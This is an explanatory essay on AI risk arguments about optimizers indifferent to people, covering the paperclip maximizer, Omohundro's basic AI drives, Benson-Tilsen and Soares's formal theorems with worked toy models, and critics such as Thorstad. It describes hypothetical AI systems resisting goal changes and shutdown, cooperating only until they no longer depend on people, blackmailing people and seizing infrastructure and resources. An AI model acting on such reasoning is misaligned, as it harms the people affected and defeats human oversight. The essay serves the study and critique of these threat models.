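# Resource Acquisition and Environmental Transformation by Optimizers Indifferent to People

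## What it means for an optimizer to be indifferent to people

An artificial intelligence could, in principle, kill people without any hostility towards them, by using up or altering things they need to live. The best-known statement of this idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk: "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you ..." The sentence appears in Yudkowsky (2008), *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He had circulated a draft of the chapter on mailing lists in June 2006.

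The sentence is about motive. Harm on this scale does not require hatred, because the matter that makes up a person has other uses, and a system with another use for it has a reason to take it. The sentence leaves open whether the system could take it. Yudkowsky was writing about an AI that already had molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing that puts individual atoms in place) and could rearrange the whole solar system, so he had already assumed more than enough ability.

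In 1999, a correspondent on a mailing list doubted that a superintelligence would concern itself with "something as prosaic as its supply of atoms". In a message headed *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom replied that if the system is even slightly better off with the atoms than without them, everyone could be dead (Bostrom, 1999). Yudkowsky later made the same point in economic terms, arguing that leaving a person alive has an opportunity cost, meaning the value of whatever else the same material could have become. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes this from a list of Yudkowsky's theses in a blog reply (Caplan, 2016).

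### A planner with a valley to use

One small example can illustrate most of the vocabulary of this debate. A company has a program lay out a valley of 100 equal plots for making ball bearings. Each year, an open pit on one plot yields three loads of ore, and solar panels on one plot yield two units of energy. A crate of bearings takes one load of ore and one unit of energy. With *m* plots dug and *p* plots under panels, the yearly output in crates is the smaller of 3*m* and 2*p*, and *m* + *p* cannot exceed 100. Output is highest when the inputs balance, so that 3*m* = 2*p*, which gives 40 pits, 60 fields of panels and 120 crates.

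The program is an *optimizer*, a system that searches for the actions or designs that score highest on some *objective*, here the number of crates. It needs a *world model* to score a layout that nobody has built yet. A world model is an internal account of the possible states and how actions change them, which here might be a list of plots with their ore and sunshine, plus rules for what a pit or a panel produces. The program's *action space* is the set of things it can do, and this can be very small even when the search is powerful. The action space contains only printing if the program just prints layouts for a manager to accept or reject, but it includes moving earth if the program drives the excavators.

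Crates are the planner's *final goal*, the thing it pursues for its own sake. Ore and energy are *instrumental goals*, which it pursues because they help with crates. A change of circumstances shows the difference. Run a cable into the valley with unlimited free energy, and the panels lose all their value to the planner while the crates keep theirs. (This does not free any land, incidentally. The best layout becomes 100 pits and 300 crates.)

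This doesn't imply that the planner craves ore. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, warns against treating instrumental goals as psychological urges. Many people have good reason to fill out their tax returns, he notes, but we wouldn't normally say they have a "drive" to do it. He also uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. More intelligence in this sense helps a planner find better layouts, but it doesn't determine what the layouts are for. Bostrom gave the name *instrumental convergence* to the thesis that many different final goals make the same instrumental goals useful. For example, a planner that makes bicycles instead of bearings can still use ore and energy.

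### The town on ten of the plots

Suppose a town of 2,000 people occupies ten of the 100 plots. If the planner leaves those plots alone, it has 90 to work with and can make at most 108 crates a year, using 36 pits and 54 fields of panels. Sparing the town therefore reduces output by 12 crates a year. The planner's response depends on its objective and, to a lesser extent, on its world model.

The planner might model the residents and value them. Its objective then also includes a bonus for leaving the town standing, and it spares the town whenever that bonus is worth more than 12 crates. A bonus worth five crates would not save anyone, so a system can place some value on people and still produce the layout that destroys them.

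It might instead model the residents but give them no weight. The world model predicts what will happen to 2,000 people when the excavators arrive, perhaps as accurately as it predicts the yield of a pit, but that prediction is not part of the score. The planner compares 120 with 108 and clears the town. Such a system models people but is *indifferent* to them, meaning that what happens to them does not affect its score.

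The remaining possibility is that the world model has no people in it. The ten plots appear as land covered in brick and asphalt, which is slower to dig than a meadow. This planner is *ignorant* of people and therefore indifferent to them, because an objective computed from the world model cannot reward or penalize something the model leaves out. As long as clearing the brick reduces the net yield by less than 12 crates, this planner also picks the layout with 120. The two planners could produce identical layouts, in which case an inspector with only the drawings could not tell which planner had made them.

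The gain from clearing the town does not have to be large. Yudkowsky made this point in an earlier work, *Creating Friendly AI*, about converting the whole solar system into computing hardware. He wrote that the last increment of benefit might be tiny, but "in the absence of any goal content that notices the current configuration" the conversion remains desirable. This condition concerns the content of the system's goals, so it applies whether the system knows a great deal about the current configuration or nothing.

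Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, give indifference an exact form. They divide the universe into regions, let the agent's utility (its score) be a sum of one term for each region, and call the agent indifferent to region *i* if its term is constant:

*U*ᵢ(*s*) = *U*ᵢ(*s*′) for all states *s* and *s*′ of the region.

The definition has no symbol for people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares bring them in by asking the reader to take one region as the place where humans live, so the definition covers systems whether or not they are aware of people. Its use of "indifferent" also differs from ordinary English, which causes a good deal of confusion. A person who is indifferent to a garden usually leaves it alone, but an agent that is indifferent to a region in this sense has no objection to any state of that region, including one in which the agent has removed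 everything useful.

So both kinds of indifferent planner can adopt the same destructive plan. They behave differently once the residents respond to it.

If the aware planner's model predicts that the residents will sabotage the excavators, the planner can look for a layout, schedule or cover story that avoids the loss. It can also trade. Suppose the town contains mechanics whose work on the machines adds 15 crates a year. Sparing the town then yields 123 crates, so the planner deliberately spares it for as long as the mechanics are worth more than the land. But a planner that predicts that people may switch it off also has an instrumental reason to prevent them, even if they live on worthless ground.

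The ignorant planner cannot offer the residents terms or hide its plans from them, because its model does not represent people. It registers sabotage only as an unusually high rate of breakdowns on certain plots, as if the ground there were boggy. If the breakdowns cause large enough losses, it will leave those plots alone, and the town will survive by accident. Its designers cannot protect the town merely by adding a bonus for people's welfare. They would first have to change the model to include people.

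The world models of real systems would somewhat blur the line between knowing about people and being ignorant of them. A planner that forecasts electricity demand may have learned that consumption in the valley rises at seven in the morning because people are getting up, or it may have learned only the rise itself. In the second case, the system tracks people's behavior without representing them as people. The distinction still matters because some of the arguments about indifferent optimizers rely on abilities, such as deceiving people or bargaining with them, that a wholly ignorant system lacks.

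### Taking things and altering surroundings

So far the planner has harmed the town by taking its land, but it can also harm the town without taking any. If the town's ten plots held no ore and lay in permanent shade, the planner would have no use for them. It would fill the other 90 plots, make its 108 crates, and leave every house standing.

The pits, however, drain acid water into the river the town drinks from. Treating the water would take five units of energy a year, and the best layout that includes treatment has 35 pits and 55 fields of panels and produces 105 crates. The planner leaves the water untreated because it can produce 108 crates that way. The poisoned river is a *side effect*, a change in the world that the objective neither rewards nor penalizes.

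When the planner takes a plot, it gains the same land the residents lose, and no engineering can make that land both a pit and a street. Poisoning the river gains the planner only the energy it saves by skipping treatment. If treatment used no energy, the clean and dirty layouts would both score 108. Preventing harm by side effect can therefore lower the planner's score only slightly, even when the planner will not give up its use of the valley, provided the objective gives the planner a reason to prevent it. One proposal is an *impact penalty*, a term that lowers the score for changing the world without listing what must be protected.

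Limiting the goal affects the two routes differently. A *bounded optimizer* has limits on its task, time, resources or degree of optimization. In the original valley, a planner that needs only 100 crates can reach its target without the town's land, so it no longer needs to take the ten plots. But it has no reason to spare them, because a layout that clears the town may reach the target just as well. It will still leave the river untreated if its objective breaks ties in favour of saving energy.

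Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms describes an AI taking the matter people are made of. The passage around it makes a broader claim, that a wholesale rearrangement of matter is fatal unless the AI selects it with regard to its effects on existing patterns such as biology and people. Such a rearrangement can kill people without using their atoms. An example from Soares, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares repeat, includes both kinds of harm. An AI with the goal of curing cancer might kidnap human test subjects, or it might multiply robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere. Kidnapping test subjects uses people themselves as a resource, and it presumably requires a world model that includes people. The laboratories need only sites and materials, and people could die when the biosphere around them fails.

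### Minsky's machine and Bostrom's paperclips

Two thought experiments have carried the idea to most of its audience. The older is due to Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT. An AI sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a mathematical function that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, and it decides to consume the Earth in order to build supercomputers that can search for a proof more efficiently. Minsky's remark is known mainly at second hand, through Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, and the Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a short reference entry, goes no further than to say that the idea possibly originates with him. He certainly held the general worry. In an epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, Minsky (1984) wrote that with self-improving,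 goal-achieving programs it would take only "the slightest accident of careless design" for the machines to put their goals ahead of human ones. (The hypothesis itself now has a proof, which AI helped to find in November 2026 and which did not cost the Earth.)

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky extended the scenario to the conversion of all the matter in the solar system and considered two ways it could happen. In the first, the AI values people but does not foresee that the conversion would hurt them, because it looks too short a distance ahead or knows too little. He expected such prediction errors to become much rarer as the system grew more intelligent. In the second, somebody has made the proof the AI's top goal, perhaps its only one, which he thought would take extraordinary recklessness on the designers' part. Only this second AI is indifferent to people, and better prediction would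 not prevent the harm, because the AI has not mispredicted anything.

The paperclip maximizer appeared in print in Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He first uses it to show that an artificial mind could have an entirely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change it. Later he uses it to illustrate an accident in which well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the resulting superintelligence turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. Bostrom did not offer this as a forecast. Yudkowsky had used a similar example on a mailing list in March 2003, but the two seem to have drawn different lessons from it. For Bostrom, the programmers specify the wrong goal, while Yudkowsky had in mind an optimization process that settles on a goal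 nobody chose.

Yudkowsky's later reference article *Paperclip maximizer* defines the agent as one that outputs whichever action it believes will lead to the most paperclips. More exactly, its score is proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. The agent need not calculate perfectly, as long as it always prefers, of any two actions whose consequences it has evaluated, the one it expects to lead to more paperclips.

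In both stories, the machine takes the Earth for raw material, but the two machines differ in what they must represent. A system that resists attempts to change its goal must have some representation of whoever is making the attempt, so Bostrom's maximizer is aware of people and indifferent to them. Minsky's machine, as described in the textbook, needs a world model that contains matter and computers, but it is unclear from the story whether that model also contains anyone who might object.

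## The case that indifference is enough to kill

Minsky's machine and Bostrom's paperclip maximizer both take the Earth because taking it raises their scores. The stories do not spell out when that would be true. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The system can meet its goal better with more resources than it already has.
2. Some of the resources people depend on would yield more than it costs to take them.
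3. Nothing in the goal counts against taking them.
4. The system is able to take them.

If all four premises hold, a system that picks its highest-scoring plan takes the resources, and the people who depended on them die. None of the premises requires the system to have any representation of people.

A little algebra shows why a tiny gain can be enough, as Yudkowsky said of converting the solar system. Let *R* be the resources the system has if it leaves people's share alone, *y* the yield of that share, *c* the cost of taking it, and *f* the score that a given amount of resources makes possible. Taking the share pays when

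*f*(*R* + *y* − *c*) > *f*(*R*).

As long as *f* keeps rising, however slowly, this is true exactly when *y* is greater than *c*. Suppose the returns diminish sharply, with *f* equal to the square root of *R*, and the system already has a million units. Ten more units, net of costs, raise its score from 1,000 to about 1,000.005. Any weight above about 0.005 on people's survival would reverse the choice, which is why critics of the argument care so much about how much the system would lose by sparing people.

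The argument depends most on whether a system would gain more than it lost by taking people's resources. By definition, an indifferent system's goal gives no weight to people. The argument also assumes the system is powerful enough to take things, and almost any open-ended goal benefits at least slightly from more resources. But although a wholly indifferent system would ignore the harm to people, its gains could still be outweighed by the machinery required, the delay, the damage from resistance, and the loss of whatever people would have supplied in trade.

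### Why more resources help

The classic defence of the first premise is *The Basic AI Drives* by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007). He expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have several "drives", which he defined as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

Omohundro's argument for the resource drive starts from consistency. In a March 2008 conference talk in Memphis, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagined an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It would drive in circles, using up time and energy without ever becoming better off by its own standards. A system that can modify itself has a reason to remove such flaws, and Omohundro thought it would eventually become an agent that maximizes expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the value it assigns to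 possible outcomes. Such an agent would acquire space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work) because these help with almost all goals, and it would have no prior concern about whom it hurt.

The consistency half of this argument is weaker than it looks, and the resource half doesn't need it. An agent whose highest-scoring outcome is to switch itself off at once can be consistent and use almost no resources. Bostrom also doubted that inconsistency is always worth removing, since an agent that never meets anyone able to exploit its incoherent beliefs may lose little by keeping them. The argument depends on the phrase "almost all goals", which Omohundro supported with examples and intuition. The theorems about power came later.

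His main example is a chess robot. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he gave the robot a score for winning as many games as possible against good players. More computing power improves its search, and money buys chess books and tutors, so it has reasons to break into computers and rob banks. It also has a reason to hurry, because resources it acquires early work for it longer and are no longer there for others to use. Where others already hold resources, Omohundro listed trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways to get them, and he noted that nothing in the chess score gives murder a negative weight. (The robot does need good players to beat, though they needn't be human.)

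The score does not reward murder either. If buying a computer took fewer resources than stealing one, the robot would buy it. Omohundro also expected these systems to develop better ways of using existing resources, such as solar and fusion energy, and these might hurt nobody. The robot in his example knows a great deal about people, or at least about their banks, so an optimizer that knew nothing about them could not do many of the things on his list.

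Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later reduced the argument for self-protection to a single conditional about a chess robot that can't play chess once it is off, and reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble understanding it. The argument for acquiring resources is harder to state so briefly. Switching the robot off ends all its chess, whereas denying it one more computer makes its chess only slightly worse, so the robot must weigh the improvement another computer would bring against the computer's price.

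### How technology changes the price

Bostrom argued that technology makes resources easier to acquire. He gave two reasons for rejecting the suggestion that a superintelligence with no competitors would stop at some modest level of resources, perhaps enough computing to run its mind and a virtual world. The argument for stopping is that people accumulate wealth partly for status, and a machine without peers would not have that motive.

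With mature technology, an agent could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including faster computers, backup systems and perimeter defences. Such projects could easily use more than one planet's resources. Acquiring more resources would also take very little effort once the agent could build von Neumann probes, spacecraft that copy themselves from local materials. One successful launch could eventually bring in the resources of a large part of the observable universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use the surplus to compute better ways of running that planet, or to defend it.

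Impatience would not necessarily stop the expansion. Suppose the agent multiplies the value of anything *t* years away by *d*ᵗ, where *d* is less than one. A probe launched in year *t* uses resources worth *c* and soon returns resources worth *y*, so its net value today is roughly *d*ᵗ(*y* − *c*). This shrinks towards zero as *t* grows but never changes sign, so if launching a probe is worthwhile now, an equally productive launch in a hundred million years is too.

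Bostrom allowed for important exceptions. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that can't easily gather resources or turn them into something useful, and a latecomer may find that rivals have already secured everything within reach. The first exception covers any AI that still depends on power stations and chip factories that people run, because it would lose more than it gained by wrecking the society that supplies it.

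But the exception lasts only as long as the agent depends on people. Bostrom's example is an agent whose sole goal is to calculate digits of pi. It cooperates with people while it expects this to yield more digits than destroying them would. Once that expectation reverses, he wrote, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn". Observers could therefore learn little from its earlier cooperation about how it would act later.

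### Why a larger Sun does not protect the Earth

In 2023, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, argued that a system completely indifferent to people would have reason to harvest the biosphere if it holds more energy than harvesting it takes. He made the argument in a series of replies to an imagined sceptic, who thought a sensible optimizer would go elsewhere because the Earth holds a tiny share of the solar system's energy. Soares thought the sceptic was wrong to compare the biosphere with the Sun, since the Sun's larger supply doesn't change whether harvesting the biosphere yields a net gain.

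Suppose harvesting the Sun yields a million units of energy and uses a thousand, while harvesting the biosphere yields ten and uses four. An optimizer that could harvest only one would choose the Sun, but one that could harvest both would gain 999,000 units from the Sun and another six from the biosphere. The Sun's size would protect the Earth only if the two projects competed for something scarce, such as a single fleet of machines. Even then, the optimizer could send the fleet to the Earth later, unless it always had a better use for it.

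Soares added that even an optimizer that left the biosphere alone could destroy it by enclosing the Sun or taking it apart, which would freeze the Earth. Speed could also matter, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. A small boost of energy at the start could let the optimizer reach more galaxies if it sped up the design or launch of probes.

His sceptic points out that people have not killed all the cows. Soares replies that people can't yet turn the material in a cow into something more useful to them than a cow, and that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car. Many of the remaining horses are kept because some people like them. In terms of the premises, the work people do for an AI gives it a reason not to take their resources, but that reason disappears once the AI can make a better trading partner out of the same atoms.

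The example of horses only partly supports this. Breeders can respond to falling demand by breeding fewer horses, but people don't need an AI's help to have children. When people stop being useful, the AI loses a reason to spare them, but it has no reason to do anything to them unless it can gain something from their land, energy or materials.

Soares also argued that, whatever the biosphere's yield, a superintelligence would have a reason to take humanity apart, because people who have built one superintelligence could build another that might threaten the first. He thought taking humanity apart would probably be easier than making everything the first system builds able to withstand whatever people produced next.

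But this reason applies only to a system that models people well enough to predict that they could build a rival and how the rival would affect its plans. An optimizer ignorant of people would only compare the resources it would gain with those it would use up. Bostrom had distinguished threats from resources in a footnote: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." Removing the threat also wouldn't require extinction. The system could destroy every chip factory and prevent people from building new ones, though it would have to keep using resources on enforcement.

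### What the objective leaves out

Designers may leave people out of a system's goal by oversight, without having decided that people don't matter. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the textbook that made Minsky's example known, wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system optimizing a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only some of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

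Suppose a river carries ten units of water a day. A program sends *x* units to a cotton farm and leaves *y* units for a town downstream, so *x* + *y* = 10. The program's score is the size of the crop, which rises with *x*, and the score does not include *y*. If the farm starts with six units and the town with four, moving one unit from the town to the farm raises the score, and so does moving each unit after that. The program therefore stops only when there is no water left to move, at *x* = 10 and *y* = 0. The town runs dry because it draws on the same limited supply as the farm.

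Adding the town to the score doesn't guarantee it any water. If the score is *x* + *y*/2, a unit of water is always worth more at the farm, so the town still gets none. If the score is *x* + 2 ln *y*, the first few units for the town are worth a great deal, and each additional unit is worth less than the one before. The program then sends eight units to the farm and leaves two for the town.

Russell's claim needs the word "often." If the farm and the town used separate rivers, the program could maximize *x* without affecting *y*. If the farm's workers lived in the town, the crop would depend on *y*, and the program would leave them some water. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, also suggests that Russell's claim is likely to hold when a system drives the variables in its objective to unusual values, but less clearly so when they need only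 reach ordinary ones. A farm that needs only six units of water has no use for the town's four. But as the post's title suggests, a demand for reliability can bring the danger back. A program that must deliver exactly six units every day, even in a drought, might dam the river and keep the rest in reserve.

As with the planner in the valley, deleting the town from the program's model would not save the town. The program would have no *y* to set to zero, but it would still send all ten units to the farm.

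*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) returns to the difficulty of specifying objectives completely and correctly, and proposes designing machines to be uncertain about their objectives. Completeness matters here because an objective can be right about everything it includes and still leave the town without water if it omits the residents' needs.

### The argument in 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case for general readers in September 2025, in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and a long online supplement. The biggest change from Omohundro's robot, which has the goal its programmers wrote, is that they expect training to produce drives that nobody chose, as Hiscott (2025) explains in *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for energy-rich food that they now indulge with sucralose, a sweetener containing no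 energy. An AI would use resources for its own strange ends in the same way that people clear orangutan habitat, without ill will towards orangutans.

In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, Soares compared the people an AI would kill to ants under skyscrapers. More sunlight and more computers would probably help an AI get more of what it was pursuing, and people would die as a side effect of the construction. Builders may never notice the ants, so the comparison better fits an optimizer that doesn't know about people. An optimizer that knows about people but is indifferent to them is more like people clearing a forest, who often know that orangutans live there.

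An AI that lives in software could still have a use for land, because it could use matter and energy to build more computers and to cool them. The supplement compares this to mining in *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?* People have no inborn interest in what lies a hundred metres underground, but they dig enormous pit mines because they want things made of metal.

The supplement also considers whether such an AI might eventually have enough. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* compares a person's need for oxygen, which has a limit, with the wish to improve the world, which doesn't. Put the two together and the whole set of preferences has no limit. The same holds for an AI with a hundred preferences if ninety-nine are easy to satisfy. Even a single modest goal, such as painting one car red, might leave room for more checks that the car really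 is red and more defences against anyone with blue paint. (Bostrom had made a similar point about an agent that makes 32 paperclips and then goes on testing them.)

Relying on a large number of preferences creates a problem for the argument. More preferences make it more likely that one can never be fully satisfied, but also that one favours leaving people alone. An AI with a preference about people is no longer indifferent to them. Soares granted in the Clearer Thinking interview that an AI might care a little about something like people. He expected it to alter them to suit its other preferences, as people turned wolves into dogs. That outcome could be terrible, but the argument for it is separate from the one about indifference, and it requires an AI that represents people well enough to have preferences about them.

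Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even an AI with limited goals could make the Earth uninhabitable. If it needed only a few solar systems, it would still begin on Earth, and the most straightforward way to reach the others would be to extract the Earth's resources first. They accept that leaving people alone would require the AI to give up only a little, but an AI that didn't care about people would need some other reason to give up anything. They don't expect people to be useful enough to provide that reason, since *Resources for Chapter 5* maintains that humans aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* says the most likely outcome is that the AI consumes the Earth for resources, though the book's title is not meant as a claim of complete certainty.

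Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could do this. As Hiscott describes their argument, the AI might first pay, persuade or blackmail people into acting for it, then break into the systems that run critical infrastructure, and finally control machines of its own. It could copy itself almost instantly and work without rest. Yudkowsky and Soares compare opposing such an AI to playing Stockfish, a chess program that will beat any human even though nobody can predict its moves.

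However, Stockfish begins with the same pieces as its opponent, while a new AI might begin with very few resources. In one real example from the book, a language model with an account on the social network X came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency after asking its audience for money to hire a server. This shows that software can gather wealth from willing donors, but taking a power grid from people who are trying to keep it is much harder. According to a review in Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares leave several questions open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. If people can resist an AI, it also has to use more of its resources to take anything from them.

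## Models in which an optimizer uses up what its goal leaves out

In 2015, Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned part of Omohundro's argument about resources into theorems about an agent planning in a simple artificial universe. Their paper appeared in a workshop's proceedings the following year. They didn't think the mathematics was difficult, and they warned that readers already convinced by Omohundro would find the theorems trivial. But stating the argument precisely makes clear the assumptions it depends on.

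### Regions, resources and cheap lunches

The model behind their definition of indifference divides the universe into *n* regions. At every time step, the agent chooses an action for each region, and the region's next state depends only on its current state and that action. The agent also holds resources, which can be energy, matter, machines or techniques. It allocates them among the regions, and a region's share determines which actions the agent can take there. An action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones. The model can also represent space travel by giving the agent's actions no effect on a distant region until the agent has spent the resources that stand for the journey.

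The agent knows all these rules and stops after finitely many steps. Its score, *U*, depends only on the final state and is the sum of the regional terms *U*ᵢ. The agent follows a strategy that maximizes *U*. If *U*ᵢ is constant, the agent is indifferent to region *i*, and its only reason to act there is to get resources for use elsewhere.

An action is *null* if it produces no resources beyond those the agent put in. A null action can still do harm, such as using energy to flatten a region and getting nothing back. A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region in which every step returns at least what the agent put in, and at least one step also produces something new. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that requires no input.

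Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of making solar panels, which uses energy at first and returns it later. Their formal definition is narrower because it requires every step to return what the agent put in. A panel that uses energy this year and returns it next year therefore qualifies only if a single time step covers both years. MIRI's *New paper*, the post announcing the work, adds that the resources must be worth more than what the agent uses to extract them. The theorems do not include this comparison, because they apply only where extraction leaves the agent with at least as many resources at every step.

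### The three theorems

Theorem 1 applies to an agent that has an optimal strategy and is indifferent to region *i*. If *i* offers a cheap lunch that needs only resources this strategy leaves idle, at least one optimal strategy includes a non-null action in *i*. Adding the lunch to the original strategy proves this, because it changes nothing outside *i*, and changes inside *i* don't affect the score. The two strategies therefore tie, and the agent has no reason either to take the resources or to leave them.

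For the agent to have a positive reason, the resources must be useful somewhere else. Let *u* be the best total it can reach in the other regions with no help from region *i*. Suppose there is a plan *b* for those regions with a total of *U*(*b*), and a cheap lunch in *i* supplies the extra resources that *b* needs. Theorem 2 is then:

If *U*ᵢ is constant and *U*(*b*) > *u*, every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region *i*.

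To prove this, let *k* be the constant value of *U*ᵢ. Taking the lunch and following *b* elsewhere scores *U*(*b*) + *k*. A strategy with only null actions in *i* gets no new resources from the region, so it scores at most *u* elsewhere and *u* + *k* overall. That is less than *U*(*b*) + *k*, so no such strategy is optimal.

Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that places some value on the region. Let Δᵢ be the largest difference the region's state can make to the score:

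Δᵢ = max |*U*ᵢ(*s*) − *U*ᵢ(*s*′)|.

If *U*(*b*) > *u* + Δᵢ, every optimal strategy still includes a non-null action in *i*. At worst, taking the lunch moves the region from its best state to its worst, which lowers utility by Δᵢ, and the gain elsewhere is larger than that.

### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a universe made of bits. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. In each region, the agent can burn one 0 or 1 per time step, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also use one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. A region's score is the number of 1s it holds at the end, multiplied by the region's weight.

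Suppose there are two regions and the agent starts with no energy. The region it values reads 0000 and has a weight of 1, and the other, *h*, reads 1011 and has a weight of 0. Without touching *h*, the agent can burn two bits of the valued region and use the energy to turn the remaining two into 1s, for a score of 2. It can't do better, because burning a third bit would leave only one to improve. But if it burns all four bits of *h*, it has enough energy to turn 0000 into 1111 and score 4. So *u* = 2 and *U*(*b*) = 4, and by Theorem 2 every optimal strategy takes something from *h*.

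Now give *h* a weight of *w*. The region can hold anywhere from zero to four 1s, so Δₕ = 4*w*. By Theorem 3, the agent still takes something from *h* if Δₕ is less than 2, which means a weight below one half. These are the best plans available:

| What the agent does to *h* | Valued region at the end | *h* at the end | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns all four bits | 1111 | XXXX | 4 |
| Burns the 0 and one 1 | 111X | 1XX1 | 3 + 2*w* |
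| Leaves it alone | 11XX | 1011 | 2 + 3*w* |
| Turns the 0 into a 1 | 10XX | 1111 | 1 + 4*w* |

With a weight below one half, the agent burns all of *h*. Between one half and 1 it still burns two bits, even though Theorem 3 no longer applies, so the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Above 1, the agent sacrifices part of the other region to fill *h* with 1s. Leaving *h* alone is never the only best plan, and it ties for best only when the weight is exactly 1. Benson-Tilsen and Soares apply this result to people living in *h*, whose needs are unlikely to match whatever the agent counts there. If the residents need the 0 in 1011, for example, a large weight on 1s won't help them, because the agent will replace that 0 with a 1.

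### How much the agent takes, and what it has to know

Theorem 2 proves that taking some resources from *h* is optimal, but not that the agent takes a lethal amount. If the valued region had started as 0111, one bit from *h* would have completed it, and the agent could have left the other three. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also prove that an indifferent agent burns all of *h*, or all but one bit, but only for the case where it values every other region and those regions contain at least as many 0s as *h* has bits.

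Let *g* be a third region, uninhabited, with four bits and also a weight of zero. The agent can now reach 1111 by burning *g*, so *u* is already 4 and Theorem 2 no longer applies to *h*. Theorem 1 does apply, and the agent may burn either region. Frank Tipler had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent will strip any region it is indifferent to whenever this yields net resources. In their own model, abundance elsewhere can remove the agent's need to take from *h* but gives it no reason to spare *h*. An agent with an open-ended goal would still have a use for both regions.

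Whether an optimizer could get more resources from the Earth's surface than it would use to collect them is an empirical question. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that each square metre of land receives roughly 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living matter, equal to about ten days of sunlight. These figures don't include the resources needed to collect that energy. People have gained a surplus from the biosphere, which is some evidence that a more capable system could too.

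Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume a perfect planner but concede that practical algorithms have to rely on approximations, so the theorems describe what a weaker system would do if it could work out how. Their agent is also not part of the universe it acts on. Nobody can damage it or switch it off unless the modeller adds special rules, and resistance by the people in *h* matters only if the rules for what *h* yields include it.

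Like the definition of indifference, the theorems need no variable for people. The agent has to know what its actions in *h* will yield, but it can treat the residents as mere bits. Whether the incentive extends to a region the agent doesn't model at all is a separate question. Each region changes only in response to the agent's action there, so the model can represent the planner digging up the town but not pollution spreading between regions, such as acid water running downstream.

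### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the theorems but doesn't think they support fears of catastrophe. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, first objects that they are familiar. Everyone already knew that an agent with no concern for humanity would treat it badly, just as he grinds coffee beans every morning without worrying about their welfare. He thinks the argument has to cover a wide variety of agents, including those that do care about people, and for these Theorem 3 only raises old questions about when one group may lose so that another can gain. (Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues more generally that no leading defence of instrumental convergence is strong enough for this purpose.)

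The theorem's familiarity is not much of a problem for an optimizer that is ignorant of people, since an obvious result can still be true. But the theorem doesn't establish whether anyone will build such an optimizer. An optimizer can also be ignorant of people without being indifferent to the region where they live. If its objective rewards intact buildings, it may spare a town to preserve its buildings, and Theorem 3 applies instead.

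Thorstad also points out that the weights come from outside the model, presumably from the designers, who could easily give the human region a large weight. The agent would then have an incentive to move resources into *h*. In the example, this happens once the weight passes 1, and the result is 1111, which is good for the residents only if they wanted more 1s.

If the optimizer is ignorant of people, the designers can't give people a weight, but they could still reward something it does represent. For example, a bonus of more than 2 for ending with *h* at exactly 1011 would make leaving *h* alone the best plan, and the residents would be safe even though the agent didn't know they existed. So Thorstad's objection partly holds. Only the designers would need to know where people live and which features of the place they depend on.

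He also suggests simple technical fixes, such as bounding the agent's utility. Every set in the model is finite, so every score already has a maximum, and a tighter bound won't necessarily help. If *n* 1s in the valued region score *n*/(*n* + 1) instead of *n*, burning *h* raises the score from 0.67 to 0.8, and an indifferent agent still does it. Shrinking the gain protects people only when the agent loses something by taking their resources. A ceiling that the agent can reach without *h* removes the gain entirely. Risk aversion, another of his suggestions, makes no difference in a model where every outcome is certain.

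Constraints would work better. If the designers remove burning from the actions available in *h*, the region offers no lunch and the theorems don't apply, whatever the agent knows. But one of Thorstad's proposals requires the agent to estimate the probability that humans would judge an act non-catastrophic, then multiply the act's utility by that probability or its square. An optimizer with no representation of people can't make that estimate.

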